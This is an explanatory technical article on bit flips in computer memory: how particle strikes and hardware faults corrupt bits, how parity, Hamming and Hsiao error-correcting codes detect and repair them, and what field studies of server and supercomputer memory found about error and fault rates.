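# Bit Flips, Error-Correcting Memory and the Reliability of Computers

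## What a bit flip is and why computers are only nearly deterministic

A bit flip is an unintended change of a binary digit inside a computer, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Flips occur in main memory, in the faster memory inside processors, and in the circuits that move data and compute with it. Radiation causes some of them, and worn or badly made components cause others. A home computer may run for a long time without a flip that its owner notices. Large computing centres contain so many memory chips that flips occur routinely, and engineers add extra bits, checks and spare hardware to catch them before they do harm.

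A bit is the smallest unit of data and has one of two values. Eight bits make a byte. Processors work on larger groups called words, which are 64 bits long on most current machines. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, and ordinary programs rely on none of them changing by itself.

Computers have a reputation for being deterministic, which means that the same program, given the same input, produces the same result every time. At any moment the machine is in a definite state, made up of the contents of its memory and the processor's registers. Each instruction is a rule that turns the present state into exactly one next state. If s₀ is the starting state and f the rule, then s₁ = f(s₀), s₂ = f(s₁) and so on, so the starting state determines the whole run. Programs do sometimes give different answers on different runs, because they read the clock, draw random numbers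 or run several threads whose relative timing varies. A programmer can in principle hold these differences of input and timing constant.

A bit flip, which the programmer cannot control, replaces s₁ with a state that f did not produce. The processor then correctly applies f to the wrong state. The same program is therefore guaranteed to give the same result on the same input only if the hardware stores and processes every bit correctly, which it does with very high probability but not with certainty. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard source for the field's vocabulary. It treats reliability as a matter of degree and probability, arguing that no system is ever totally reliable because faults are unavoidable.

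### How a memory cell holds a bit

Main memory consists of DRAM, dynamic random-access memory. Each DRAM cell has a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as its switch. The capacitor represents one value when charged and the other when empty. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to renew every cell many times a second. The memory is called "dynamic" because of this constant refreshing, as the physicist James Ziegler explains in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*.

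*Soft Error Susceptibility of 4F2 DRAM and FeRAM* (Biswas, Duan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a design in which the switch is off while the cell holds its bit, and the wire that serves the cell, the bitline, rests at half the supply voltage. To read the cell, the memory turns the switch on. The cell's charge mixes with the charge on the bitline and shifts the bitline's voltage slightly up or down, and an amplifier at the end of the line detects the direction of the shift. The amplifier then drives the cell back to its full voltage.

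Much of the computer's near-determinism comes from this last step. A capacitor that has lost a little charge still reads correctly, and reading it restores the charge, so small disturbances do not add up over time. But once a cell has drifted past the dividing point, the amplifier writes the wrong value back at full strength, and the original value can no longer be recovered from the cell.

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the faster kind of memory, used inside processors. An SRAM cell is a flip-flop, a circuit of four or six transistors in two halves that hold each other in place while the power is on, so it has no storage capacitor to drain. To flip the cell, a disturbance has to push one half far enough, and for long enough, to make the other half switch too. The new state is then as stable as the old one.

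### What happens when a particle strikes

An energetic charged particle that passes through silicon knocks electrons loose along its path. Each electron leaves behind a hole, a vacancy that behaves like a positive charge. In *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, Stewart Rauch, a former IBM engineer, writes that the particle frees about 44 femtocoulombs of charge, or roughly 275,000 electrons, for each million electronvolts (MeV) of energy it loses. (A femtocoulomb is a millionth of a billionth of a coulomb.) Alpha particles, the helium nuclei that uranium, thorium and their decay products emit, mostly carry between 4 and 10 MeV. One that starts with 5 MeV and stops in the silicon frees about 220 femtocoulombs.

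The electric field around the cell's transistor then pulls the electrons one way and the holes the other. Some of the charge diffuses away or recombines, and the rest reaches the cell as a short pulse of current. The bit flips if the collected charge exceeds the cell's critical charge, which is the smallest amount that changes its state.

Critical charge is approximately the cell's capacitance multiplied by the change in voltage it can tolerate. In simulations by Biswas and colleagues, a cell of 3 femtofarads had a critical charge of about 0.6 femtocoulombs and a cell of 7 femtofarads had one of about 1.8. Dividing charge by capacitance gives tolerances of about 0.2 and 0.26 volts. Fewer than 4,000 misplaced electrons are enough to flip the smaller cell, while a single alpha particle frees more than a million. The cell's main protection is its small size, because the alpha particle spreads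 its charge along a track of 20 to 50 micrometres and a modern cell, far less than a micrometre across, collects charge from only a short piece of it.

The effect of a strike also depends on whether the cell is holding a bit or being written. The same simulations modelled heavy ions, which satellites encounter in space, striking a coming generation of cells with vertical transistors. In these transistors the holes cannot easily escape, and their positive charge makes the transistor conduct briefly while it is switched off. When the cell is holding a bit, its capacitor and the bitline are at different voltages, so charge flows between them and the stored voltage moves towards the halfway level, falling for a 1 and rising for a 0. During a write, the capacitor and bitline are at the same voltage, so even a very strong strike hardly disturbs the cell.

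On the ground, the particles that cause flips are mainly alpha particles and neutrons. Alpha particles come from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging. Neutrons come from cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space. When a cosmic ray hits the upper atmosphere, it sets off a shower of secondary particles. According to Ziegler, more than 95 per cent of those that reach the ground are neutrons.

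A neutron has no electric charge, so it frees no electrons directly and passes easily through walls and casings. It does damage only when it hits the nucleus of an atom in the chip, which is rare. Sometimes the nucleus recoils and travels a few micrometres as a charged particle. According to Rauch, the more important case is when the nucleus breaks up. In one such reaction, a silicon nucleus throws out two protons and two neutrons and becomes an unstable magnesium nucleus, which then splits into another neutron, three alpha particles and a carbon nucleus. The charged fragments free electrons as an alpha particle from the packaging would, but they start among the transistors. Slow neutrons once added a third source by splitting a form of boron in the glass that manufacturers used as insulation, but the industry has largely removed that form from its chips.

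Shrinking a memory cell has two opposing effects on how often its bit flips. Lower voltages and capacitances reduce the critical charge, which is the charge needed to corrupt a bit, but smaller transistors also collect less of the charge that a particle frees, as the review *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* explains. In DRAM the second effect outweighed the first for a long time, and the rate per bit fell steeply, because manufacturers kept the critical charge from shrinking along with the cell. The simulated cells without a storage capacitor show how much depended on that choice. Their critical charges were 0.04 to 0.12 femtocoulombs, and a particle only about a tenth as intense could upset them.

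### How engineers found the cause

In 1974 Intel introduced the 2107, a DRAM chip that stored about four thousand bits. Later in the decade these chips began to show random errors that did no lasting damage. *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories* (May and Woods, 1979) traced such errors to alpha particles from uranium and thorium, which were present in the packaging at a few parts per million. May and Woods, both Intel researchers, had first presented the finding at a conference in 1978. Their evidence came partly from exposing chips to polonium, which emits alpha particles, and they introduced the concept of critical charge. According to Rauch, the uranium came from the water used by the Colorado plant that made the ceramic packages, which mine tailings upstream had contaminated. The ceramic lids emitted between 200 and 700 alpha particles per square centimetre in a thousand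 hours, compared with a typical 20 to 50.

Also in 1979, Ziegler, then at IBM, and W. A. Lanford of Yale predicted in the journal *Science* that cosmic rays would upset computer memories on the ground. Until then engineers had suspected only alpha particles and electronic noise. An IBM team published direct evidence in 1994. *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, by O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, describes the experiments, in which one set of chips produced errors at sea level but none under twenty metres of rock. Lage (1993) argued that cosmic rays had become the main source of such errors in advanced SRAM, because purer materials gave off fewer alpha particles and newer transistors collected less of the charge each particle freed.

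The oldest known case on the ground dates from 1976 but was identified after more recent ones. That year the Los Alamos laboratory took the first Cray-1 supercomputer on a six-month trial, and its staff logged 152 memory errors in about 910 hours of running. Nobody then knew the cause. More than thirty years later, *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* (Normand, Wert and colleagues, 2010) used the error count, the number of bits and the flux of neutrons at Los Alamos to calculate how large a target each bit would have presented to the neutrons if they caused the errors. The result was 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ square centimetres, within the range of 1 to 8 × 10⁻¹¹ measured on other memory chips of the same type and era. This agreement makes neutrons the likely cause, though the evidence comes from similar chips and not from a test of the machine itself.

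### Other causes of wrong bits

Cosmic rays are the best-known cause of flipped bits, but there are several others. Some DRAM cells leak charge faster than their neighbours, either from manufacture or after years of use, and may lose it before the next refresh. A defect in circuitry that many cells share, such as the part that selects a row, can make thousands of working cells unreadable. A poor solder joint or worn connector between memory and processor can corrupt data that the cells stored correctly. Embedded Computing Design's *A tutorial in radiation-induced single event upsets* also lists voltage fluctuations, electromagnetic interference and unwanted coupling between circuits. People can cause flips too. Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who warms the memory with a hairdryer until the errors let a program get past a security check.

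A wrong bit looks the same whatever caused it, so engineers have to infer the cause from other evidence, mainly whether the error recurs in the same place. If it happened only once, they may have to rely on ruling out other causes. Airbus blamed a particle for an A320's sudden drop in October 2025 on this basis, according to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre.

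### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is the physical or design cause of a wrong state, such as a particle strike, a stuck memory cell or a programmer's mistake. An error is a wrong value in the machine that results from the fault. A failure occurs when the system does something wrong that a user or another system can see. For example, an alpha particle strikes a memory cell (fault), which changes a stored price (error), and a customer receives a wrong bill (failure).

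The numbers of faults, errors and failures can differ enormously. One broken row circuit is a single fault, but it may produce a new error each time a program reads from that row, and so account for thousands of errors in a day's log. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure. They also point out that the terms depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a memory chip delivers a wrong bit, the chip has failed, but for the computer around it that failure is a fault, which the computer may survive.

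Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as most particle strikes, happens once. It can leave a soft error, which O'Gorman and colleagues describe as data that differ when read back from what was written, in a chip that is undamaged and works normally afterwards. Rewriting the data corrects the error. A permanent or hard fault, such as a cell stuck at 1, is still there after every rewrite. An intermittent fault comes and goes in the same place, for example only when the chip is hot or when neighbouring cells hold a certain pattern. Avižienis and colleagues also apply "intermittent" to transient faults and to programming mistakes that are hard to reproduce, but memory engineers generally keep the term for hardware that malfunctions on and off.

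The rate of such events is measured in FIT, short for "failures in time", although the events counted are often faults or errors and not failures in the strict sense. One FIT is one event per billion hours of a device's operation. A billion hours is about 114,155 years, according to Intel's *Failure Rates*, so a device rated at 1,000 FIT has one event about every 114 years on average. Rates add up across devices, so a thousand such devices have a combined rate of a million FIT, or an average of one event every 1,000 hours, about six weeks. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) concludes that soft errors, though rare in any single device, become inevitable in large numbers of devices.

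### What an uncaught flip can do

Take the number 5, which a program has stored as an integer of 32 bits. Engineers count the bits from the right, starting at zero, and bit *n* is worth 2ⁿ. In the number 5 only bits 0 and 2 are set, worth 1 and 4. If bit 30 flips, the value grows by 2³⁰:

```
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000101  =              5
01000000 00000000 00000000 00000101  =  1,073,741,829
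```

The effect of the flip depends on how the program was going to use the 5. If the program has finished with it, or is about to write a new number in its place, the flip has no consequence. This is a common reason why errors do not become failures.

Suppose instead that the 5 is a position in a list of ten entries. The program now looks for entry 1,073,741,829. If each entry takes four bytes, that is about four gigabytes past the start of the list, almost certainly in memory the program is not allowed to use. The operating system then stops the program, and the user sees a crash. A crash may be serious on an aircraft or in a hospital, but the user can at least tell that something went wrong.

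The 5 could also be the quantity on an order, and a flip could turn it into 1,073,741,829. Multiplying a price by that number is a valid operation, so the program does it correctly and stores the wrong total. This is silent data corruption, a wrong result that no hardware or software check reports. Somebody will probably notice a number this large. But a flip can affect any of the 32 bits, and a flip in bit 0 turns the 5 into a 4. The customer then pays for four items, the warehouse ships four, and the backup copies record four. The 32 bits are identical to those of a 4 that the program meant to store, so the error can't be detected from them alone.

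## How error-correcting memory finds and repairs a wrong bit

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits, called check bits, with every word so that the computer can detect a flip such as the one that turned the 5 into a 4. The memory controller, the circuit that carries data between the processor and main memory, calculates the check bits when it writes a word and tests them when it reads the word back.

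### One parity bit

The simplest safeguard is to store a second copy of every bit. If the two copies differ, one of them is wrong, but there is no way to tell which. Notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison list this as one drawback and the doubled storage as the other.

A parity bit detects a single error with much less extra memory. The controller sets this one extra bit to 0 or 1 so that the total number of 1s, including the parity bit, is even. The number 5 is 101 in binary, with two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. The number 4 is 100, with one 1, so its parity bit is 1. If the controller stores a 5 and the lowest bit flips, the memory holds the bits of a 4 with the parity bit of a 5. The total number of 1s is now odd, so the controller detects the error on the next read.

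Parity cannot repair an error because it does not show which bit flipped. With 32 data bits and one parity bit, a flip in any of the 33 makes the number of 1s odd. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the controller accepts the wrong word. Parity therefore detects only odd numbers of flips.

One parity bit can check a word of any length, so longer words need proportionally fewer check bits, but they are also more likely to contain errors that parity misses. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, calculated this risk. If each bit has a small chance *p* of being wrong, a word of 1/*p* bits has about a 1/e, or 37 per cent, chance of having no wrong bits. It has about a 1/(2e), or 18 per cent, chance of having exactly two, which parity misses.

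Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted computers to correct errors as well as detect them. The laboratories had built two relay computers for the Aberdeen Proving Ground, with 8,900 relays between them, and early on a relay malfunctioned two or three times a day. The machines checked themselves, which kept these errors out of the results, but an error often halted the calculation, and nobody was there to restart it at night or on weekends. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, Hamming came in one Monday in 1947 to find that a long weekend calculation had stopped because of an error near its beginning. He reasoned that if a computer could detect an error, there ought to be a way to locate it.

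### Hamming distance

The Hamming distance between two words of the same length is the number of positions in which they differ. The distance between 0101 and 0100 is 1, and the distance between 0101 and 1010 is 4. A codeword consists of data bits and their check bits, and it is valid only if the check bits agree with the data. The smallest distance between any two valid codewords determines how many errors the code can detect and correct.

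With parity, the smallest distance between valid codewords is 2, meaning that any two differ in at least two bits. A single flip always produces an invalid word, but that word is one flip away from several valid ones, so the decoder (the part of the controller that tests the word) cannot tell which was stored. If the smallest distance is 3, a word with one wrong bit is one flip from the original codeword and at least two from every other, so the decoder can restore the nearest one. Two flips can make it restore the wrong codeword, because the word may then be two flips from the original and only one from another.

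In a code with distance 4, a word with two wrong bits is two flips from the original and at least two from every other valid codeword, so the decoder cannot mistake it for a single error. It still cannot repair the word, because several valid codewords may be equally near. The code therefore corrects one error and detects two. Three errors, however, can leave the word one flip from the wrong codeword.

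The decoder has only the damaged word, so it restores the valid codeword that differs from that word in the fewest bits. This method assumes that flips are rare and independent of one another. One flip is then far more likely than three, and the nearest codeword is almost always the right one. If one fault can flip several bits of the same codeword, the nearest codeword may well be wrong.

### Hamming's code for four data bits

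The best-known code with distance 3 protects four data bits with three check bits. It is usually written (7,4) because four of its seven bits are data. Hamming numbered the positions 1 to 7 from the left. The check bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits are in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

Each check is a parity test on four of the seven positions. The checks are numbered 1, 2 and 4, and the numbers of the checks that cover a position add up to that position's number. Checks 4 and 1 cover position 5 because 5 = 4 + 1, and all three cover position 7 because 7 = 4 + 2 + 1.

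```
position      1  2  3  4  5  6  7
check 1       *     *     *     *
check 2          *  *        *  *
check 4                *  *  *  *
codeword      0  1  1  0  0  1  1
```

Take the data 1011, which is the number 11. Position 3 receives 1, position 5 receives 0, and positions 6 and 7 receive 1 each. The controller then chooses the check bits so that each check covers an even number of 1s:

- Check 1 covers positions 3, 5 and 7, which hold 1, 0 and 1. That is already an even number of 1s, so position 1 gets a 0.
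- Check 2 covers positions 3, 6 and 7, which hold 1, 1 and 1. Position 2 gets a 1 to make the number even.
- Check 4 covers positions 5, 6 and 7, which hold 0, 1 and 1, so position 4 gets a 0.

The codeword is 0110011. If the bit at position 5 flips, the word becomes 0110111. When the controller reads the word, the decoder repeats the three counts. It counts three 1s for check 1, four for check 2 and three for check 4. It writes 1 for each odd count and 0 for each even one, with check 4 on the left and check 1 on the right, and obtains 101. This binary number, called the syndrome, equals 5, the position of the flipped bit. The decoder changes that bit back to 0, which restores the codeword 0110011, and reads the data, 1011.

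The method works because each position belongs to a different set of checks, so each single flip produces a different pattern of odd counts. This also protects the check bits. If the check bit at position 4 flips, only check 4 comes out odd, and the syndrome is 4. A syndrome of zero means the decoder has found no error. Three checks have 2³ = 8 possible outcomes, exactly enough for seven positions and the case of no error. In general, *k* check bits can locate a single error among *m* data bits and the check bits themselves if 2ᵏ is at least *m* + *k* + 1.

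The syndrome depends only on which positions flipped, not on the data. Suppose positions 5 and 6 both flip, so that the word becomes 0110101. Check 4 covers both positions, so the two changes cancel. Of these positions, check 1 covers only 5 and check 2 covers only 6, so both checks come out odd. The syndrome is 011, or 3. The decoder therefore flips position 3, which was correct, giving 0100101, with three wrong bits instead of two. The data bits are now 0101, so the stored value has changed from 11 to 5.

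A miscorrection is an attempted repair that leaves the word with more wrong bits than before. In the (7,4) code, every double error causes one. The code has 16 valid codewords, and each has seven neighbours that differ from it by one bit. Together these make 16 × 8 = 128 words, which is every possible seven-bit word. The decoder therefore always finds a valid codeword within one flip, and after a double error it is always the wrong one.

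### An eighth bit, and what three flips do to it

Hamming's remedy was to add one more parity bit over the whole word, which raises the minimum distance between codewords from 3 to 4. The codeword 0110011 contains four 1s, so the eighth bit is 0 and the stored word is 01100110. The decoder now uses both the syndrome from the three original checks and whether the total number of 1s is even.

A single flip makes the overall count of 1s odd, and the syndrome gives its position. If the count is odd but the syndrome is zero, the eighth bit itself has flipped and the data are sound. Two flips leave the count even but make the syndrome nonzero, so the decoder reports an error that it cannot repair.

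| Flipped positions | Word read | Overall count | Syndrome | Action | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | even | 0 | none | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | odd | 5 | changes position 5 | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | even | 3 | flags the word | none |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 10110110 | odd | 7 | changes position 7 | 1010 |

The last row shows the limit of the code. The three flips are in positions 1, 2 and 4, all check bits, so the data are still correct. But each of the three checks comes out odd because its own check bit has flipped. This gives the syndrome 111, or 7, and the overall count is odd as well. A single flip in position 7 would give the same results, so the decoder changes position 7, corrupting a correct data bit. It delivers 1010 (decimal 10) instead of 1011 (decimal 11) and records a successful repair. If the controller writes the result back to memory, later reads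 will detect no error, because the new word is a valid codeword.

### The code in server memory

Using eight bits to store four doubles the storage needed, but the overhead falls as the word grows. For 64 data bits, Hamming's condition requires seven check bits, since 2⁷ = 128 exceeds 64 + 7 + 1 = 72, while 2⁶ = 64 falls short. The overall parity bit brings the total to eight. This SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting) code is standard in server memory and stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, or 12.5 per cent more. A module built from chips that each supply eight bits at a time needs nine chips instead of eight. Most home computers have no check bits on their memory modules. Servers with DDR5, a recent generation of memory, usually store eight check bits for every 32 data bits, which doubles the overhead to 25 per cent.

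IBM's 702, an early commercial computer, used only parity checking in its memory. According to *Reliability, Availability, and Serviceability of IBM Computer Systems* (Hsiao, Carter and colleagues, 1981), the memory of the later 7030, known as Stretch, used a modified Hamming code that could correct one error and detect two.

Hamming's version is awkward to build for 64 data bits. The overall parity bit covers all 72 positions, and the circuit that counts so many bits is slower than the others, although the controller has to use it on every read. Mu-Yue Hsiao of IBM published a better arrangement in 1970. In their patent on the circuits, Hsiao and Kolankowsky (1971), in *Optimum Apparatus And Method For Check Bit Generation And Error Detection*, do without the overall bit. Eight checks cover the word, and every bit belongs to an odd number of them. Each check bit belongs to one check, 56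 of the data bits belong to three, and the remaining eight data bits belong to five. (There are exactly 56 ways to choose three checks out of eight.)

One flip therefore makes an odd number of checks come out odd. Two flips make an even number come out odd, because any check that covers both bits stays even. The even number is never zero, since no two bits belong to the same set of checks. The decoder can tell one error from two by whether the number of odd checks is odd or even. Each check covers only 27 of the 72 bits, so three layers of three-input logic gates can compute it, while a check of all 72 would need four. The syndrome is no longer the number of the faulty position, so the decoder has a separate small circuit for each of the 72 bits that detects its pattern. The first data bit, for example, belongs to checks 1, 2 and 4, and the decoder flips it when only those three are odd.

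Counting syndromes gives a rough estimate of how often such a code miscorrects three flips. Eight checks can produce 2⁸ = 256 syndromes, of which 128 contain an odd number of failed checks. Single errors account for 72 of those 128 and leave 56 unused. Three flips also produce one of the 128. If it is among the 72, the decoder changes the matching bit, and the repair is wrong. If it is among the unused 56, no bit matches and the decoder can flag the word. If three-bit errors were spread evenly over the 128 syndromes, the decoder would miscorrect 72/128 of them, or 56.25 per cent.

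Thunig, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, checked every case by simulation. Of the 59,640 ways to flip three bits out of 72, Hsiao's code miscorrected 56.45 per cent, leaving four wrong bits in each, and flagged the other 43.55 per cent. Errors of five and seven bits gave almost the same shares. The code flagged 99.18 per cent of four-bit errors but missed the other 0.82 per cent, because the four flips had turned one valid codeword into another. The same rough calculation predicts roughly this share, since only one of the 128 syndromes with an even number of odd checks is zero, and 1/128 is 0.78 per cent. Thunig and colleagues note that their figures for three and four flips agree with Hsiao's.

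The large code is a real improvement on the small eight-bit code, which miscorrects every triple error, but some decoders may lose part of that improvement. Buch (2023) points out in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* that recognising the unused syndromes takes additional logic, which a simple textbook design might lack. Such a decoder would treat any error in an odd number of bits as a single-bit error. The percentages also weight every combination of bits equally. Real faults tend to hit bits that share a chip or a wire, so the share of miscorrections on a given machine depends on which combinations its faults produce.

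Buch, who works for the memory maker Micron, considers memory in cars, where an undetected error may be more dangerous than an interruption. Buch calculates that the 64 + 8 code detects 71.48 per cent of all possible multi-bit errors if it also corrects single errors. If the decoder only detects errors, the same eight check bits catch every error of up to three bits and 99.6 per cent of larger ones. Hamming had already pointed out that a designer can give up correction for better detection. However, a single flip that the code could have repaired then interrupts the machine.

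Another option is to use more check bits than correction requires. Buch's example has 16 check bits for 256 data bits, where ten would suffice for SECDED. Sixteen check bits give 65,536 possible syndromes, and single-bit errors use only 272 of them, so a larger error seldom produces the same syndrome as a single-bit error. The code still corrects single-bit errors, and it detects 99.58 per cent of multi-bit errors on average. Its storage overhead is 6.25 per cent, half that of the standard code. But a longer codeword has more places for a second error to occur before the first is repaired, which was Hamming's objection to long words.

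### What the machine does next

When the decoder finds a single wrong bit, called a correctable error, the controller repairs the word on its way to the processor, and the program continues with the correct value. On most servers the controller also logs the error. The cell in the memory chip may still hold the wrong value, so many systems write the corrected word back, either at once or during scrubbing, a periodic pass through the whole of memory. Operators can usually ignore a single log entry, but repeated entries for the same address suggest a permanent fault, and many operators replace the module before a second bad bit turns up in the same codeword.

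An uncorrectable error is one that the decoder detects but cannot repair. The controller then has no correct word to deliver. The crudest response is to stop the machine, much as Hamming's relay computers abandoned their calculations. Hsiao and colleagues describe a more careful procedure in which the system assesses the damage, isolates the fault and then resumes operation.

Modern operating systems do this in units called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. If the damaged page is an unchanged copy of something on disk, the system can replace it with a fresh copy. If the page holds the only copy of one program's data, the system can end that program, stop using the page and keep everything else running. If the page belongs to the core of the operating system, the whole computer usually has to stop. Users may lose work, but they do not receive a wrong answer.

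A computer keeps running after an undetected error, which can lead to silent data corruption. Hamming contrasted this with a telephone exchange, where calls take many more or less independent paths and a temporary malfunction causes an occasional wrong number. A computation usually follows a single long path, so one undetected error can invalidate everything after it.

In the rare case where four flips produce another valid codeword, the log contains no entry. After a miscorrection, it contains an entry that looks exactly like one for a correct repair. Thunig and colleagues propose using that entry as a warning. The controller can interrupt the processor whenever it corrects something, rightly or wrongly, so that software can check the data by other means. Their software keeps a checksum for each data structure, such as the sum of all the numbers in a list, and updates it whenever the program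 changes the data. It recalculates the checksum from scratch only after an interrupt. If the result does not match, the software treats the supposed repair as an uncorrectable error.

The method was tested on seven small programs, with a million simulated three-bit errors for each variant. It cut the number of wrong results caused by miscorrection by 98.5 per cent on average, but the programs executed 29 per cent more instructions, which is a considerable increase for ordinary software. The test also simulated the error-correcting hardware.

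Without such a second check, an operator can only infer that a logged repair was probably genuine. Hsiao and Kolankowsky assumed that errors are statistically independent, which makes three in one codeword extremely unlikely. That assumption fails when one fault damages several bits of the same codeword, so the log is less reliable the more often this happens.

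## How often several bits fail together

SECDED protects data well only if codewords rarely contain more than one wrong bit. Independent flips would almost never put two wrong bits in the same codeword, but this happens far more often in real machines because between a fifth and a quarter of memory faults damage more than one bit.

### The prediction for independent flips

A server with one terabyte of memory might have 576 chips, 512 for data and 64 for check bits. If flips arrive at random, at an average rate of *L* per hour across the whole memory, about *LT* flips arrive in *T* hours, and the average number of pairs of flips is (*LT*)²/2. If each flip is equally likely to land in any of the *W* codewords, any two have one chance in *W* of landing in the same codeword. The expected number of double hits is therefore (*LT*)²/(2*W*). The formula also holds when *LT* is far below 1, where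 (*LT*)²/2 is roughly the chance that two flips arrive at all.

A realistic value for *L* comes from Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), whose *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* gives fault rates for servers with DDR4, the generation of memory before DDR5. Chips from one manufacturer had 54.92 FIT of faults that hit a single bit. About a third of these (32.83 per cent) were probably transient, which makes 18 FIT per chip. The whole server would then suffer one such flip about every eleven years. If the machine checks and repairs all of its memory once a day, the calculation runs as follows:

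```
L = 576 × 18 / 10⁹         1.04 × 10⁻⁵ flips per hour
T                          24 hours
W = 2⁴⁰ bytes / 8 bytes    1.37 × 10¹¹ codewords
(LT)² / 2W                 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ double hits per day
× 365                      8 × 10⁻¹⁷ double hits per year
```

The server would have one double hit in about 12 million billion years, nearly a million times the age of the universe. An error in the assumed flip rate would hardly matter. Double hits increase with the square of that rate, so the server would need about 110 million times as many flips to reach one double hit a year.

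The daily repair in this example is scrubbing, a periodic pass through memory that writes corrected words back. A soft error therefore lasts no longer than the interval between passes. Without scrubbing, a flip in a word that programs seldom use can remain until a second bit in that word flips, after which the code can no longer repair the word.

The yearly number of double hits is proportional to *T*, so a server that scrubbed once a year instead of once a day would have 365 times as many, which is still only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. A server that ran for five years without scrubbing would have less than one chance in a trillion of a double hit.

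Scrubbing does not remove permanent faults. The calculation can account for them by including all 54.92 FIT of single-bit faults and assuming that none goes away. The expected number of double hits after five years is then about 7 × 10⁻¹². If each fault damaged only one bit, double errors would therefore be negligible even without scrubbing.

### Errors in Google's servers

Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber's *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009) was the first large study of memory errors in working computers. It used logs collected from most of Google's servers between January 2006 and June 2008. The fleet had six types of server, with memory from several manufacturers and error-correcting codes throughout. Three of the six types had scrubbers, which typically checked a gigabyte in 45 minutes. The others found errors only when a program read the affected word.

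| In one year | Machines | Memory modules |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a correctable error | 32.2% | 8.2% |
| Share with an uncorrectable error | 1.3% | 0.22% |
| Average number of correctable errors | 22,696 | 3,751 |
| Median number, among those with any | 277 | 64 |

The errors were concentrated in a small share of modules, which does not fit errors that strike at random. About 92 per cent of modules had none in a given year, and on every server type the worst fifth of the affected modules produced more than 94 per cent of the errors. If errors had struck all modules independently at the average rate of 3,751 a year each, every module would have had thousands. The standard deviation across modules was 36 times the average, whereas independent errors at that rate would have made it less than 2 per cent of the average.

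Depending on the type of server, a module that had a correctable error in one month was 35 to 228 times as likely to have one the next month as a module that had not. An uncorrectable error was 27 to 431 times as likely in a month with correctable errors as in a month without them, and 65 to 80 per cent of uncorrectable errors followed a correctable one in the same month. The most likely explanation is that a single defect first corrupts one bit of a codeword and later several, or corrupts different numbers of bits depending on the data stored.

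Schroeder and colleagues advised operators not to replace most modules that had logged only correctable errors. Even on the worst server types, only about 2 per cent of modules with a correctable error went on to have an uncorrectable one in the same month, so most of the discarded modules would have kept working. Google replaced a module after its first uncorrectable error, which also shut the machine down.

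Schroeder and colleagues also tested whether particles caused most of the errors. A scrubber finds soft errors whether or not the machine is busy, so in servers with scrubbers the number of soft errors should not depend on the workload. But error rates in those servers rose with processor use. Temperature did not explain the rise, because its effect nearly disappeared when they compared equally busy machines. They concluded that most errors came from permanent faults or from corruption on the way between memory and processor.

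### Why counting errors misleads

Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues argued in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (2015) that an error count is a poor measure of the hardware's health. On most servers of the time, the hardware recorded one corrected error in a register and discarded any others until the operating system read and cleared the register, usually every few seconds. A system that read the register every five seconds could therefore log at most 17,280 errors a day, however many occurred.

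A stuck cell that a busy program keeps reading can add log entries at close to this rate, while a particle strike typically leaves one entry or a few. The number of logged errors therefore depends on how often the operating system checks for them, which programs are running and whether they use the damaged cells. A few permanent faults account for most of the errors counted, although a transient fault can do as much harm.

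One study compared two supercomputers to show the size of the effect. Hopper, in Oakland, California, had about 6,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), and Cielo, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, had about 8,500. Both used DDR3 memory, the generation before DDR4, with the same memory controllers and chips from the same three manufacturers. The logs covered 45 billion chip-hours.

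Hopper's memory was better than Cielo's by the count of faults, with 25 per billion chip-hours compared with Cielo's 40. Counting errors instead would make Hopper's memory look much worse, because Hopper logged about four times as many.

Error counts are also a misleading way to compare the codes. Cielo's rate of uncorrected errors was only a third of Hopper's, even though its code corrected a smaller share of logged errors, 99.806 per cent against 99.991 per cent. Hopper's percentage was higher because its total included thousands of harmless repeat errors from the same few faults.

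Error rates can be far higher than fault rates. Schroeder and colleagues reported at least 25,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory. A chip like those in Hopper holds about a thousand megabits, so the equivalent rate would be about 25 million errors per billion hours, compared with Hopper's 25 faults. The machines and memory generations differ, so this comparison gives only an order of magnitude, but it suggests roughly a million logged errors for every fault.

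The difference between errors and faults also affects how to interpret Google's result on permanent faults. One stuck cell can cause more logged errors than thousands of particle strikes, so most errors can come from permanent faults even when many faults are transient. On Hopper, about 45 per cent of faults were transient.

Sridharan and colleagues counted all the errors from one chip as a single fault, dated from the first error. They classed the fault as permanent if errors appeared in more than one scrubbing interval (24 hours on Cielo), because it had then survived a repair, and as transient otherwise. This method would merge separate faults in the same chip, but at the measured rates they expected fewer than two chips to have more than one fault. Sridharan and Liberty had earlier sorted eleven months of errors from another large cluster into single-bit, multi-bit and multi-chip failures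 in *A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field*.

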